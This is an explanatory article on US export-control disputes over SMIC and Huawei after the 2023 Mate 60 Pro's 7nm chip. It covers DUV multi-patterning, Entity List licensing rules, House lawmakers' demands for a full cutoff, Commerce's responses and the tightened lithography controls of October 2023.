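# Congressional demands to cut off SMIC and Huawei after the 2023 Mate 60 Pro

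## The Mate 60 Pro chip and the export rules in force in September 2023

Huawei is a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it makes chips that other firms design. The United States had restricted exports to Huawei since 2019 and to SMIC since 2020, yet in late August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with an advanced chip made by SMIC. In September, Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, led by Michael McCaul of the Foreign Affairs Committee and Mike Gallagher of the Select Committee on China, demanded that the Commerce Department revoke every license for sales to the two companies and impose full sanctions on both. The dispute continued through several rounds of new rules, and in 2026 a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act,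 proposed writing tighter controls on chipmaking tools into law.

The phone went on sale on August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the export controls, was visiting China. Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) reports that Huawei advertised the phone's satellite calls but didn't say how powerful its processor was. That information came from TechInsights, which takes electronics apart at a laboratory in Ottawa. Its analysts had a phone within a week, stripped the epoxy off the processor, a Kirin 9000S, and recognized features of the silicon as SMIC's. They then measured the chip's smallest structures, such as the spacing between transistor gates and between the lowest metal wires. These were finer than in SMIC's 14-nanometer (14nm) process and coarser than in the 5nm chips the firm had examined, so the analysts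 classed the chip as 7nm, which is the name of a generation of chip technology and not the size of any one feature.

*Huawei Strikes Back*, by TechInsights' vice chair Dan Hutcheson, put the chip two to two-and-a-half generations behind those of Apple and Samsung. Its manufacturing process was also less advanced than the 5nm process that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had used for Huawei's earlier Kirin 9000, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process*. The new chip alarmed Washington because a Chinese factory had made it, without the machines that most people thought were necessary.

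### Making a 7nm chip with older machines

A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers write the limit as

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an NA of 1.35. That gives a half-pitch of about 36 nanometers, so one exposure cannot print lines closer together than about 72 nanometers. The tightest wiring in a 7nm-class chip repeats roughly every 40. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, with a wavelength of 13.5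 nanometers, can print such lines in one go, but SMIC cannot buy them.

Engineers get around this limit with multi-patterning, which splits the pattern for one layer into two or more sparser patterns, each coarse enough for the DUV machine to print. The factory exposes the wafer through the first mask and etches that set of lines, then coats the wafer again and prints the second set in the gaps. The finest layers can take more than two passes. Each pass has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, because a small shift leaves two lines touching or a connection missing.

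The research firm Rhodium Group, in *All In*, describes multi-patterning with DUV as slower, more costly and more resource-intensive than EUV, with lower yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work). Putting a layer through the machine three times instead of once means the same factory finishes fewer wafers, and every added step is another chance to introduce a defect.

The method is still practical, as TSMC had already shown. Rhodium Group points out that TSMC used no EUV in the 7nm processes of 2018 and 2019 that produced Apple's A12 and A13 phone processors, and Apple sold more than 116 million phones with those chips in 2019. Hutcheson wrote that he was surprised by the "legions of people" who had thought a 7nm process without EUV impossible or uneconomic. SMIC has since taken the method further. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning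 Lithography* reports that TechInsights found a newer SMIC process in the processor of a later Huawei phone, the Mate 80 Pro Max.

Phone chips, however, are easier to make than the much bigger chips that train and run large AI models, because a single defect can ruin a whole die, the piece of silicon that becomes one chip. Rhodium Group compares the A13, at 98 square millimeters, with Nvidia's A100 AI chip, at 826. About 600 of the small dies fit on a standard wafer, but only 66 of the large ones. If 20 random defects land on each wafer and each spoils a different die, 580 of the 600 phone dies are still good, a yield of 97%, compared with 46 of the 66 AI dies, or 70%.

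The gap widens quickly as defects increase. A wafer with 100 randomly scattered defects, some of them on the same die, would yield on average about 508 good phone chips (85%) but only about 14 good AI chips (22%). The Kirin 9000S, at 107 square millimeters, is close to the A13 in size. So the Mate 60 Pro was good evidence that SMIC could make 7nm phone processors, but much weaker evidence that it could make large AI chips at a tolerable cost. Rhodium Group thought SMIC might eventually make such chips too, if it had enough money and was willing to accept poor yields. Chinese firms were also working on "chiplets", small dies that are joined in one package to replace a single large die.

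### How an export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, usually restricts sales to a foreign company by putting it on the Entity List rather than banning them outright. The Entity List is a public list of foreign parties that BIS has reasonable cause to believe are acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Anyone who wants to send a listed company an item covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) must first apply for a license. For Huawei and SMIC, this requirement applied to everything under the EAR, including ordinary goods that would not need a license for another Chinese buyer.

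The supplier, not the listed company, applies for the license. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the application and approve it, deny it or return it without action, usually because something was missing or the applicant withdrew. *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) describes this process and stresses that the list "is not an embargo". In guidance on Huawei, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) told companies that they could still pay Huawei for goods and accept payment from it for goods lawfully shipped. The full blocking sanctions that the lawmakers wanted would end such transactions.

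The effect of a listing depends on its review policy. The strictest is a policy of denial, which instructs officials to refuse applications. Under a presumption of denial, an application will probably be refused but can still be approved. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each sale on its merits. The committee that manages the list can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to modify an existing entry, so any department on the committee could block a change to the terms for Huawei or SMIC.

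### The rules for Huawei

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List on May 16, 2019. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019) cited a federal indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran, and it set a presumption of denial for license applications covering all items. The listing left a large gap because Huawei designed its own processors and had them made in Taiwan, and chips made there were generally outside the EAR even if the factory used a lot of American equipment.

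BIS closed the gap in two steps with a Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), a rule that extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology or tools. The first version, of May 2020, dealt with chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's own designs. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. In August 2020 BIS therefore dropped the test of who designed the item, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). Under the revised rule a foreign-made item needed a license when two conditions held:

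- the item was the direct product of specified US technology or software, or came from a plant whose major equipment was;
- the seller knew that the item would go into, or help to make, something that Huawei produced, bought or ordered, or that Huawei was a party to the deal.

An industry association asked BIS to exempt older chips, such as those at 28nm and above, and BIS refused. Under the revised rule, Huawei could not get TSMC's chips without BIS's permission. The accusation that SMIC broke the law by making the Kirin 9000S also rests on this rule, because its wording was not limited to factories outside China.

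The same rule was more lenient toward foreign-made items that could support telecom equipment only below the 5G level, for which BIS would review applications case by case. American suppliers got similar treatment in practice, and in 2020 Qualcomm received permission to sell Huawei 4G smartphone chips. *U.S. stops granting export licenses for China's Huawei* (Freifeld, Alper and Nellis, 2023) reported that by early 2023 officials had stopped approving most Huawei licenses and were drafting a formal policy of denial that would include 4G items. No such policy had appeared by the end of February, when Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told McCaul's committee that the Huawei policy was still "under assessment", as quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy*. Older licenses could still be in force.

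### The rules for SMIC

SMIC faced looser restrictions than Huawei. BIS added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List on December 18, 2020, citing evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern in the Chinese military industrial complex". The Federal Register notice, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers and below, including EUV technology. BIS was to review everything else case by case. SMIC also had no foreign direct product rule (FDPR) of its own. The lawmakers' letter of September 14, 2023, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published, asks BIS to refuse SMIC all items, "not just those below 14nm", although the listing set the threshold at 10 nanometers.

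A Commerce official told reporters at the time that SMIC mostly made older chips and would certainly need an American tool to get to 10 nanometers. The official called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020). The rule's weak point was the word "uniquely". An EUV machine plainly meets that test, but a DUV machine can print 28nm chips in one pass and 7nm chips in several, so it is not unique to advanced production. Much of the other equipment in a chip factory is just as versatile. McCaul's side had complained about this wording for years, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) repeats the point that it risked producing few restrictions, if any. The Mate 60 Pro supports this criticism at least in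 part, because SMIC passed the 10nm limit using DUV machines, the kind of equipment the test was least likely to cover.

The 14nm figure in the lawmakers' letter most likely comes from a later set of controls. On October 7, 2022, BIS required licenses for items going to any factory in China that made advanced chips, with a presumption of denial if the owner was Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the threshold for logic chips, which include processors, as 16 or 14 nanometers and below. By September 2023, SMIC was under both rules, and the newer one was stricter.

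But the newer rule applied factory by factory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee objected that only SMIC South, the company's most advanced production line, faced a presumption of denial, while the rest of SMIC had "little to no restrictions". That last claim is too strong, because every SMIC company on the list still needed a license for every item under the EAR. However, BIS reviewed those applications case by case and approved nearly all of them in the one period with published figures.

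### What BIS approved in 2020 and 2021

Those figures cover November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021. Commerce gave them to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in May 2021, and on October 21 the committee voted, at McCaul's request, to release them. The counts and values below are from a summary by the law firm Foley Hoag, *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. The last row is from Freifeld and Alper's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (2021).

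| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113, worth $61.4 billion | 188, worth $41.9 billion |
| Returned without action | 48, worth $29.8 billion | 17, worth $1.2 billion |
| Denied | 2, worth $57 million | 1, worth $57 million |
| Approvals for goods that needed a license only because of the listing | 80 | 121 |

Critics of BIS found the table damning because BIS had denied only two Huawei applications, even though Huawei was supposedly under a presumption of denial. But the denials understate how much BIS stopped, because it returned another 48 Huawei applications, worth almost half as much as those it approved. Suppliers also tend to apply only when they expect to succeed, which raises approval rates.

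The dollar value of approved licenses can exceed the value of what is shipped, because applicants estimate at the start how much they might sell over the license's term, which is generally four years. Commerce said in 2021 that exporters use only about half of all licenses. The Huawei FDPR further raised the company's total by covering foreign-made consumer goods that BIS had never controlled before. BIS later gave office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors as examples of what it had approved. The rule also required licenses for items that Huawei would never receive, such as test equipment for a foreign factory that supplied it.

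The figure of about $103 billion that appeared in the press is the sum of the two totals and may also count some sales twice. SMIC's one denied application was worth $57,408,000, and Huawei's two totaled $57,408,002. A single application probably named both companies and was counted under each, and the same could be true of some approvals.

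## What the House lawmakers demanded and whether SMIC had broken the law

Lawmakers were asking Commerce to cut off both companies well before the Mate 60 Pro. On December 21, 2020, three days after BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, McCaul and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, asked for a foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covering SMIC. They repeated the request in a letter to Raimondo on March 18, 2021, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021) published. They also wanted BIS to raise the threshold in the listing from 10 to 16 nanometers and to replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing". The new wording would have covered DUV machines regardless of how SMIC planned to use them. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, had just extended an agreement to sell SMIC DUV machines through 2021, and the two lawmakers asked Raimondo to persuade the Dutch government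 to block the sales.

At a hearing on July 20, 2023, Gallagher complained that new controls were "stuck" in "interagency purgatory". He urged Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official, to seek a vote in the End-User Review Committee, which manages the Entity List, on denying Huawei all US technology. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for More China, Huawei Controls*, Kendler replied that the rules already allowed Huawei "absolutely no advanced technology". Ely Ratner of the Defense Department said the administration was still waiting for data on what a wider ban would cost.

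Eight days later Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on his committee, sent Raimondo a narrower request. They asked her to lower the data-transfer threshold of 600 gigabytes per second that helped determine which AI chips the October 2022 rules restricted, because companies could design chips to stay under it. They also asked her to consider stopping Chinese firms from renting restricted computing power through cloud services. Their letter named neither Huawei nor SMIC (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi*, 2023). The phone gave lawmakers a new argument for going further, namely that SMIC had broken US law.

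### The seven demands of September 14

On September 6, Gallagher said that SMIC "may have violated" the FDPR and that Commerce should end all technology exports to SMIC and Huawei, according to Fox Business' *Chair of bipartisan panel on China calls for blocking tech exports*. Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Semafor that the matter "might need additional sanctions".

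All ten signers of the September 14 letter to Estevez were Republicans. Four chaired full House committees: McCaul (Foreign Affairs), Cathy McMorris Rodgers (Energy and Commerce), Mike Rogers (Armed Services) and Gallagher (the Select Committee on China). The signers reasoned that US technology is so common in chipmaking that a 7nm SMIC chip in a Huawei phone suggested a violation. In its press release, *McCaul Leads House Chairs Urging Action Against Huawei and SMIC* (2023), the Foreign Affairs Committee called it a "blatant violation". The signers wanted a briefing by September 28 and seven immediate actions, which the committee published in full.

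Four of the seven demands concerned licensing. The lawmakers wanted Huawei, SMIC and all their subsidiaries on the Entity List and subject to a foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Both companies were already on the list, and Huawei already had an FDPR. The changes would therefore have been an FDPR for SMIC and automatic coverage of subsidiaries, since a listing at the time applied only to the companies it named. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that American toolmakers build much of their equipment in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and that some of it could go to SMIC without a license because SMIC had no FDPR. An FDPR could also have reached Dutch and Japanese machines, whether or not those governments agreed.

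The lawmakers demanded a policy of denial for Huawei on everything under the EAR, which would have ended the case-by-case treatment of 4G goods. They wanted the policy to cover spin-offs such as Honor, a phone business that Huawei had sold and BIS had not listed.

They demanded the same policy for SMIC, which would have stopped tools and spare parts for its older production lines as well as its advanced ones. They also asked BIS to remove SMIC's license exceptions, which let exporters ship certain goods without applying for a license. This would probably have changed little. Exceptions do not apply to a company on the Entity List unless its entry allows them, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022).

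Revoking all existing licenses, which BIS can do without notice, would have had the quickest effect. Under a policy of denial alone, suppliers with recent licenses could have kept shipping for years, some into 2027.

Estevez could not have ordered the remaining three actions himself. Full blocking sanctions would have required the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the President declare an emergency over a foreign threat and freeze property. Presidents normally do this by executive order, and the Treasury Department then names the companies. Blocking sanctions would also have stopped Americans from buying SMIC's chips or providing services to either firm.

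The lawmakers' proposed ban on imports of SMIC chips had a shakier legal basis. They cited a provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* that lets the President restrict imports by anyone who "violates any national security export control" under a specified section of export law, so the President would first need a violation. Congress had also repealed that section in August 2018, when it rewrote the export-control statute, but left the cross-reference in place. SMIC's lawyers could have argued that nobody can violate a control under a repealed section. The government might have answered that the new statute carried the old controls forward.

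Finally, the lawmakers wanted criminal charges against executives of both companies. BIS agents can investigate, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Willful violations of the FDPR carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026). Prosecutors would have had to prove that particular executives knew their conduct was unlawful, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

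### The appeal to the White House

On October 6 McCaul and Gallagher went over Estevez's head and wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. They accused BIS of failing to update and enforce the October 2022 rules, and of listening to the industries it regulates more than to Congress. Their letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published, called for four actions:

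- update the October 2022 rules and issue them in final form, closing the workarounds for chips and tools;
- impose full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei;
- require a license to provide cloud computing to companies in China;
- enforce a 60-day limit for the Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose use of US goods BIS has been unable to check. A company that fails to complete a check in that time is supposed to move to the Entity List.

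On the last point, they complained that BIS had taken 27 companies off the Unverified List on August 22, after an average of 728 days on it. The letter did not repeat the demand to revoke licenses, but blocking sanctions would have made most licenses useless. Sullivan was also a better person to ask for sanctions, because he coordinated policy among the departments that would have to act.

The two chairmen gave Sullivan two weeks to respond to three requests. They asked whether any agency had formally opposed the 2022 rules, and whether any member of the End-User Review Committee had formally raised concerns about licensing for SMIC. They also wanted a classified briefing on why Raimondo, who had played down SMIC's production in September, was calling its capabilities "deeply disturbing" by October.

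Gallagher followed with a video on October 7, the first anniversary of the rules. In the transcript, *Chairman Gallagher Calls for Export Controls* (2023), he says Commerce did nothing to stop Huawei and SMIC from making a chip "in violation of our own export rules". A month earlier he had said SMIC "may have" broken them, and no US agency had announced a finding in between. In December the Foreign Affairs Committee was more careful, saying the chip "should be an export control violation" (quoted in Xie, 2023, *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*).

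The September signers also said BIS had granted licenses worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" for companies such as SMIC. The published figures for Huawei and SMIC, which cover only about five months, come to roughly $103 billion, less than half of it for SMIC. Licenses from other months and for other Chinese companies might bring the total to $200 billion or more, but the lawmakers gave no figures for those licenses. Actual sales must have been far lower, at least for SMIC, whose 2022 revenue was about $7.3 billion. Gallagher's phrase in the video, "billions worth of U.S. technology", is easier to support.

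In October McCaul and Gallagher said that SMIC was now "more advanced than any current U.S.-based foundry". This is true if a foundry means a factory that mainly makes chips for other companies. GlobalFoundries, the largest American one, had stopped developing 7nm chips in 2018, and TSMC's plant in Arizona had not yet begun production. But Intel was making its own processors in Oregon and Arizona with a process comparable to TSMC's 7nm, so the United States as a whole was not behind SMIC.

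### Did SMIC need a license to sell Huawei the chip?

Lawmakers and commentators often treated two separate accusations as one: that SMIC sold chips to Huawei without the required license, and that SMIC got its machines or parts illegally.

The accusation that SMIC illegally sold the chips depends on the Huawei FDPR. The rule covers a chip if it was made using US technology or US-derived equipment and SMIC knew it was for Huawei. BIS would have to prove both conditions, and that SMIC supplied the chip without a license.

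American technology was almost certainly involved. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7nm factory needs. One American machine could be enough to meet the condition, because BIS counts equipment that is essential at any stage of production, including testing, as a major component of a plant. The chip's design probably met the condition as well. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei most likely used pirated American design software, because US vendors had been unable to renew its licenses since 2020.

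SMIC almost certainly knew the chip was for Huawei, because a Huawei subsidiary had designed it. The rule also covers transfers within China, so it could apply even if the chip never left the country. BIS has not disclosed any license for the sale, and one is unlikely because Kendler said in July 2023 that Huawei could have no advanced technology.

SMIC's best-known defense, that it bought its machines before the rules changed, doesn't answer the accusation about the chips. The May 2020 version of Huawei's FDPR did exempt some work in progress. According to ArentFox Schiff's *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei*, an item from a plant with US-derived equipment qualified if its production had started before May 15, 2020. SMIC started making the processor for a phone launched in August 2023 much too late to qualify. A license to ship a machine to SMIC also wouldn't ordinarily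 cover the chips that SMIC later made with it for Huawei.

When and how SMIC bought the machines does matter to the other accusation. CSIS found that the rules before October 2022 allowed SMIC to acquire everything it needed to make 7nm chips. SMIC was already producing 14nm chips in 2019, and chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment from one generation to the next.

The evidence about later purchases is mixed. CSIS quotes analysts at the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, who said SMIC bought tools for "28nm" production and lied about using them for 7nm. One industry source told CSIS that illegal diversion of materials and spare parts was "rampant". Others said the rumors about complete machines were entirely false and that third parties, not American firms, had diverted the parts. Nobody offered proof either way. CSIS concluded that Huawei and SMIC had clearly used US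 technology, but that it was "not quite as obvious" whether anyone had broken the law. That uncertainty is more justified for the tools than for the chips, where the case against SMIC is fairly strong.

### Estevez's testimony and the enforcement record

On March 21, 2024, McCaul asked Estevez at a hearing whether SMIC had violated the rules. "Potentially, yes," Estevez said. "We will have to assess." He would not say whether BIS was investigating. Alper and Freifeld (2024), who reported the exchange for Reuters, noted that SMIC and Huawei had previously denied wrongdoing. McCaul told Estevez that he was no scientist, but "I would say they did." SMIC's shares fell by as much as 5.5% in Hong Kong, according to Bloomberg Law's *SMIC 'Potentially' Broke Law If It Made Huawei Chip, US Says* (2024).

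Estevez also played down the achievement. He said that SMIC had obtained its tools before the controls were updated and that the tools would "ossify over time", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says*. Having obtained the tools earlier may explain how SMIC made the chip without smuggling, but it is no defense under Huawei's FDPR. He also said the process's yield was too low for any commercial company to sustain. CSIS's industry sources put SMIC's yield at only about 50%, compared with 76% for TSMC's early 7nm production in 2017. But China could subsidize the difference. CSIS estimated that $4.2 billion a year would pay for the entire output of a 7nm plant making 35,000 wafers a month, the size SMIC planned.

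By late 2026 neither BIS nor the Justice Department had announced a finding, penalty or prosecution against SMIC over the Mate 60 Pro chip. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee letter in November 2024, McCaul was still complaining to Estevez of "egregious inaction" on Huawei. The closest thing to an official finding was BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on May 13. BIS warned companies that using certain Chinese AI chips could itself be a violation, because Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls". It cited a high probability that making or transferring the chips had required a license under Huawei's FDPR, among other rules. Much of that reasoning would apply to the phone chip too, but the guidance did not mention that chip, and its presumption about AI chips was not a ruling against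 SMIC.

BIS has instead fined suppliers, which are easier to reach than a Chinese factory:

- Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping hard drives to Huawei, the largest penalty in BIS's history, according to Supply Chain Dive.
- Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, paid about $252 million in February 2026. BIS (2026) said that in 2021 and 2022 the company had sent about $126 million of ion implanters to a listed Chinese customer by way of South Korea, without licenses. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts. The customer was SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).
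- The German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million. BIS's *News and Updates* says that Bosch had sold Huawei about $72 million of sensors and software that needed licenses under the FDPR.

The Applied Materials case shows that American machines reached SMIC unlawfully after its listing. BIS did not say whether SMIC used them for 7nm chips. Prosecutors have focused more on smuggling. In a statement of November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged under the Trump administration over smuggled semiconductors, but did not mention SMIC.

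### The arguments over a full cutoff

The best practical argument for denying SMIC everything is that BIS would no longer need to know what SMIC does with each machine. Most tools for 28nm chips also work for 7nm, so narrower rules depend heavily on what the customer tells the seller. A full cutoff would also deprive SMIC of spare parts for the American machines it already has. Gallagher also wanted to deter violations by showing that any firm that flouted US law would lose access to US technology.

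American companies objected that they would lose money they needed for research. Kendler said at the July 2023 hearing that some firms relied on profits from China to pay for research and development at home. Companies also feared that foreign rivals would take the business. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites. One industry source told CSIS that Japanese firms were "gorging themselves on Chinese revenue". Some of the increase was probably stockpiling, which US controls had encouraged, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*. An FDPR for SMIC could have stopped part of this trade, but it risked a quarrel with the allies whose cooperation Washington was seeking.

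Independent analysts worried more that a cutoff would help Chinese toolmakers by sending them customers. Revenue at the ten largest rose 39% in the first half of 2023, to $2.2 billion. CSIS quotes an estimate that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market grew from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, although most of those sales were of tools for making older chips. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a priority by 2014, long before the restrictions on SMIC, so it is hard to say how much a tighter cutoff would have added to the toolmakers' growth.

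The nearest precedent is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of memory chips. In December 2022 BIS put it under a presumption of denial for all items, stricter terms than SMIC faced. According to press reports cited by CSIS, YMTC had to shelve its most advanced product, but by late 2023 it was confident enough to restart advanced production, thanks to subsidies, equipment it already owned, and Dutch, Japanese and Chinese tools. This suggests that a cutoff by the United States alone can cause real delay but may not stop a well-funded company that has prepared for it.

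A full cutoff could have disrupted the supply of ordinary chips, too. SMIC had a large and growing number of customers for its 28nm chips, and blocking sanctions would have forced American buyers to find other suppliers. China could also have retaliated. At the July hearing, Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat on Gallagher's committee, pointed out that China had just restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and said she expected more restrictions like these.

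McCaul rejected the commercial objections. "Commercial interests must have no influence in law enforcement matters," he wrote to Estevez in November 2024, as quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls* (2024). That is a good reason to punish a proven violation even when it costs American firms money, but BIS had not formally found that SMIC had violated anything. Whether BIS should also refuse SMIC parts for 28nm production is a separate policy choice with tradeoffs to weigh.

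## Commerce's response and the October 2023 rules

The Biden administration was noncommittal about the phone at first. On September 5, 2023, Sullivan told reporters that the government needed more information before it could characterize the chip. On September 15, the day after the House chairs wrote to Estevez, a BIS spokesperson told Radio Free Asia (2023) that the bureau was trying to learn more about the "purported 7nm chip", although TechInsights had already published its teardown. The spokesperson also defended the existing controls, saying they had "knocked Huawei down and forced it to reinvent itself" at substantial cost.

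BIS promised to answer the chairs' letter "via appropriate channels". The chairs had asked for a briefing by September 28, but it is unclear whether they got it. McCaul and Gallagher did not mention one when they wrote to Sullivan on October 6.

### What Raimondo told Congress

Raimondo discussed the phone on September 19 at a House Science Committee hearing about the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said China had "bushwhacked" her by launching the phone during her visit, and asked what she could do about Huawei's patents. Raimondo said the announcement had upset her. She said the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale", according to the transcript in *Chips on the Table* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2024).

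She would not discuss particular investigations, but said Commerce looked into every case where it found credible evidence that a company had evaded the controls. She also said Commerce had added more than 700 Chinese entities to the Entity List since she took office. She told another member that what the United States did "on offense", by investing in its own industry, mattered much more than restrictions.

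At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on October 4, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, asked Raimondo what gaps in the export rules might have let a targeted company make an advanced chip. According to the Senate transcript, she called the reports about Huawei "incredibly disturbing" and said "we need different tools" and more money for enforcement. She cited the $300 million Seagate fine as proof that Commerce could be tough.

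Raimondo asked for the tools in two bills, the GUARD Act and the RESTRICT Act, but did not name a gap in the export rules. She said the bills would write into law Commerce's powers over information and communications technology, so that it could "go after connected apps". Those powers deal mainly with foreign technology used in the United States, so they would have done little about American machines in a Chinese chip factory.

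In their letter to Sullivan, published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures* (2023), McCaul and Gallagher treated Raimondo's October remarks as a change of mind. But they misquoted her and applied her words to the two companies' capabilities, when the transcript shows she was describing the reports. She did not retract her earlier remark about scale, and the two remarks are compatible, since a new chip can be worrying before a factory makes it in large numbers. Her tone hardened by December 11, when she called the processor "deeply concerning" and promised the "strongest action possible", as Xie reported.

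Raimondo's claim about scale described only the evidence Commerce had three weeks after the launch, and it has proved a poor guide to SMIC's ability to make phone chips. SMIC was planning a plant that would process 35,000 wafers a month. At the 50% yield that industry sources gave CSIS, the plant could make more than 9 million processors the size of the Kirin 9000S each month. That figure reflects planned capacity rather than actual output, but Huawei was still using SMIC for its top phones in late 2025, by then with a newer process.

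Her claim holds up better for large AI chips. If random defects spoil half of the phone-sized dies, only about one in 200 dies as big as Nvidia's A100 would be flawless, or about one per three wafers. Chip designers can get more usable chips by switching off faulty sections or joining smaller dies. By May 2025 Huawei's Ascend AI chips were important enough for BIS to warn companies against using them, though it did not say how many SMIC had made.

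### The tighter limits on chipmaking tools

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released three rules that updated the October 2022 controls. Officials said in the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that the changes would close loopholes and limit China's military modernization. The officials did not mention SMIC or Huawei.

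Of the new rules, the one on chipmaking tools mattered most to SMIC. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added more types of equipment to its control list and extended the license requirements, which had covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. Some of the additions came from public comments on the 2022 rules. One commenter pointed out that BIS had restricted machines that deposit cobalt by electroplating, but not machines that plate it without an electric current. BIS agreed and added the second type, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

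Another commenter warned that Chinese foundries might resell equipment, or a whole production line, to makers of military products. BIS replied that such transfers already needed its permission and that toolmakers typically had staff on site to help run the machines. On-site staff are a weaker safeguard at SMIC's most advanced lines, because the October 2022 rules had restricted Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China.

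The biggest change for SMIC concerned lithography machines, which BIS sorted partly by their overlay. Overlay is how far a new pattern is out of line with one already on the wafer. The rules use dedicated chuck overlay, which applies to patterns that the same machine prints while the same holder, or chuck, grips the wafer. Multi-patterning depends on low overlay. For wiring that repeats every 40 nanometers, an error of 2.4 nanometers is 6% of that distance.

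Dutch rules that took effect on September 1, 2023, with a grace period until January 1, 2024, already required a license for ASML's immersion DUV machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometers or less. BIS used the same measure but added a second band, up to 2.40 nanometers. Rhodium Group found that this band covered the NXT:1970Ci, which is two generations older than the first machine on the Dutch list, the NXT:2000i. The generation between them, the NXT:1980Di, also falls in the new band.

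| Overlay | ASML machines | Dutch rules of 2023 | US rules of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and newer | License required | On the control list |
| Above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970Ci, NXT:1980Di | No license required | On the control list, with a 0% de minimis level when the machine is for making advanced chips |

ASML builds these machines in the Netherlands, so BIS needed a legal way to control their export. A foreign-made product normally escapes US export rules if controlled American content makes up less than a certain share of its value, called the de minimis level, which is usually 25% for sales to China. BIS set this level at 0% for machines in the second band, so ASML could not escape the rules by keeping the American share small. Rhodium Group thought BIS was claiming authority even over machines with no American connection, but that question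 has little practical importance because ASML's lithography machines use lasers made in San Diego by its subsidiary Cymer.

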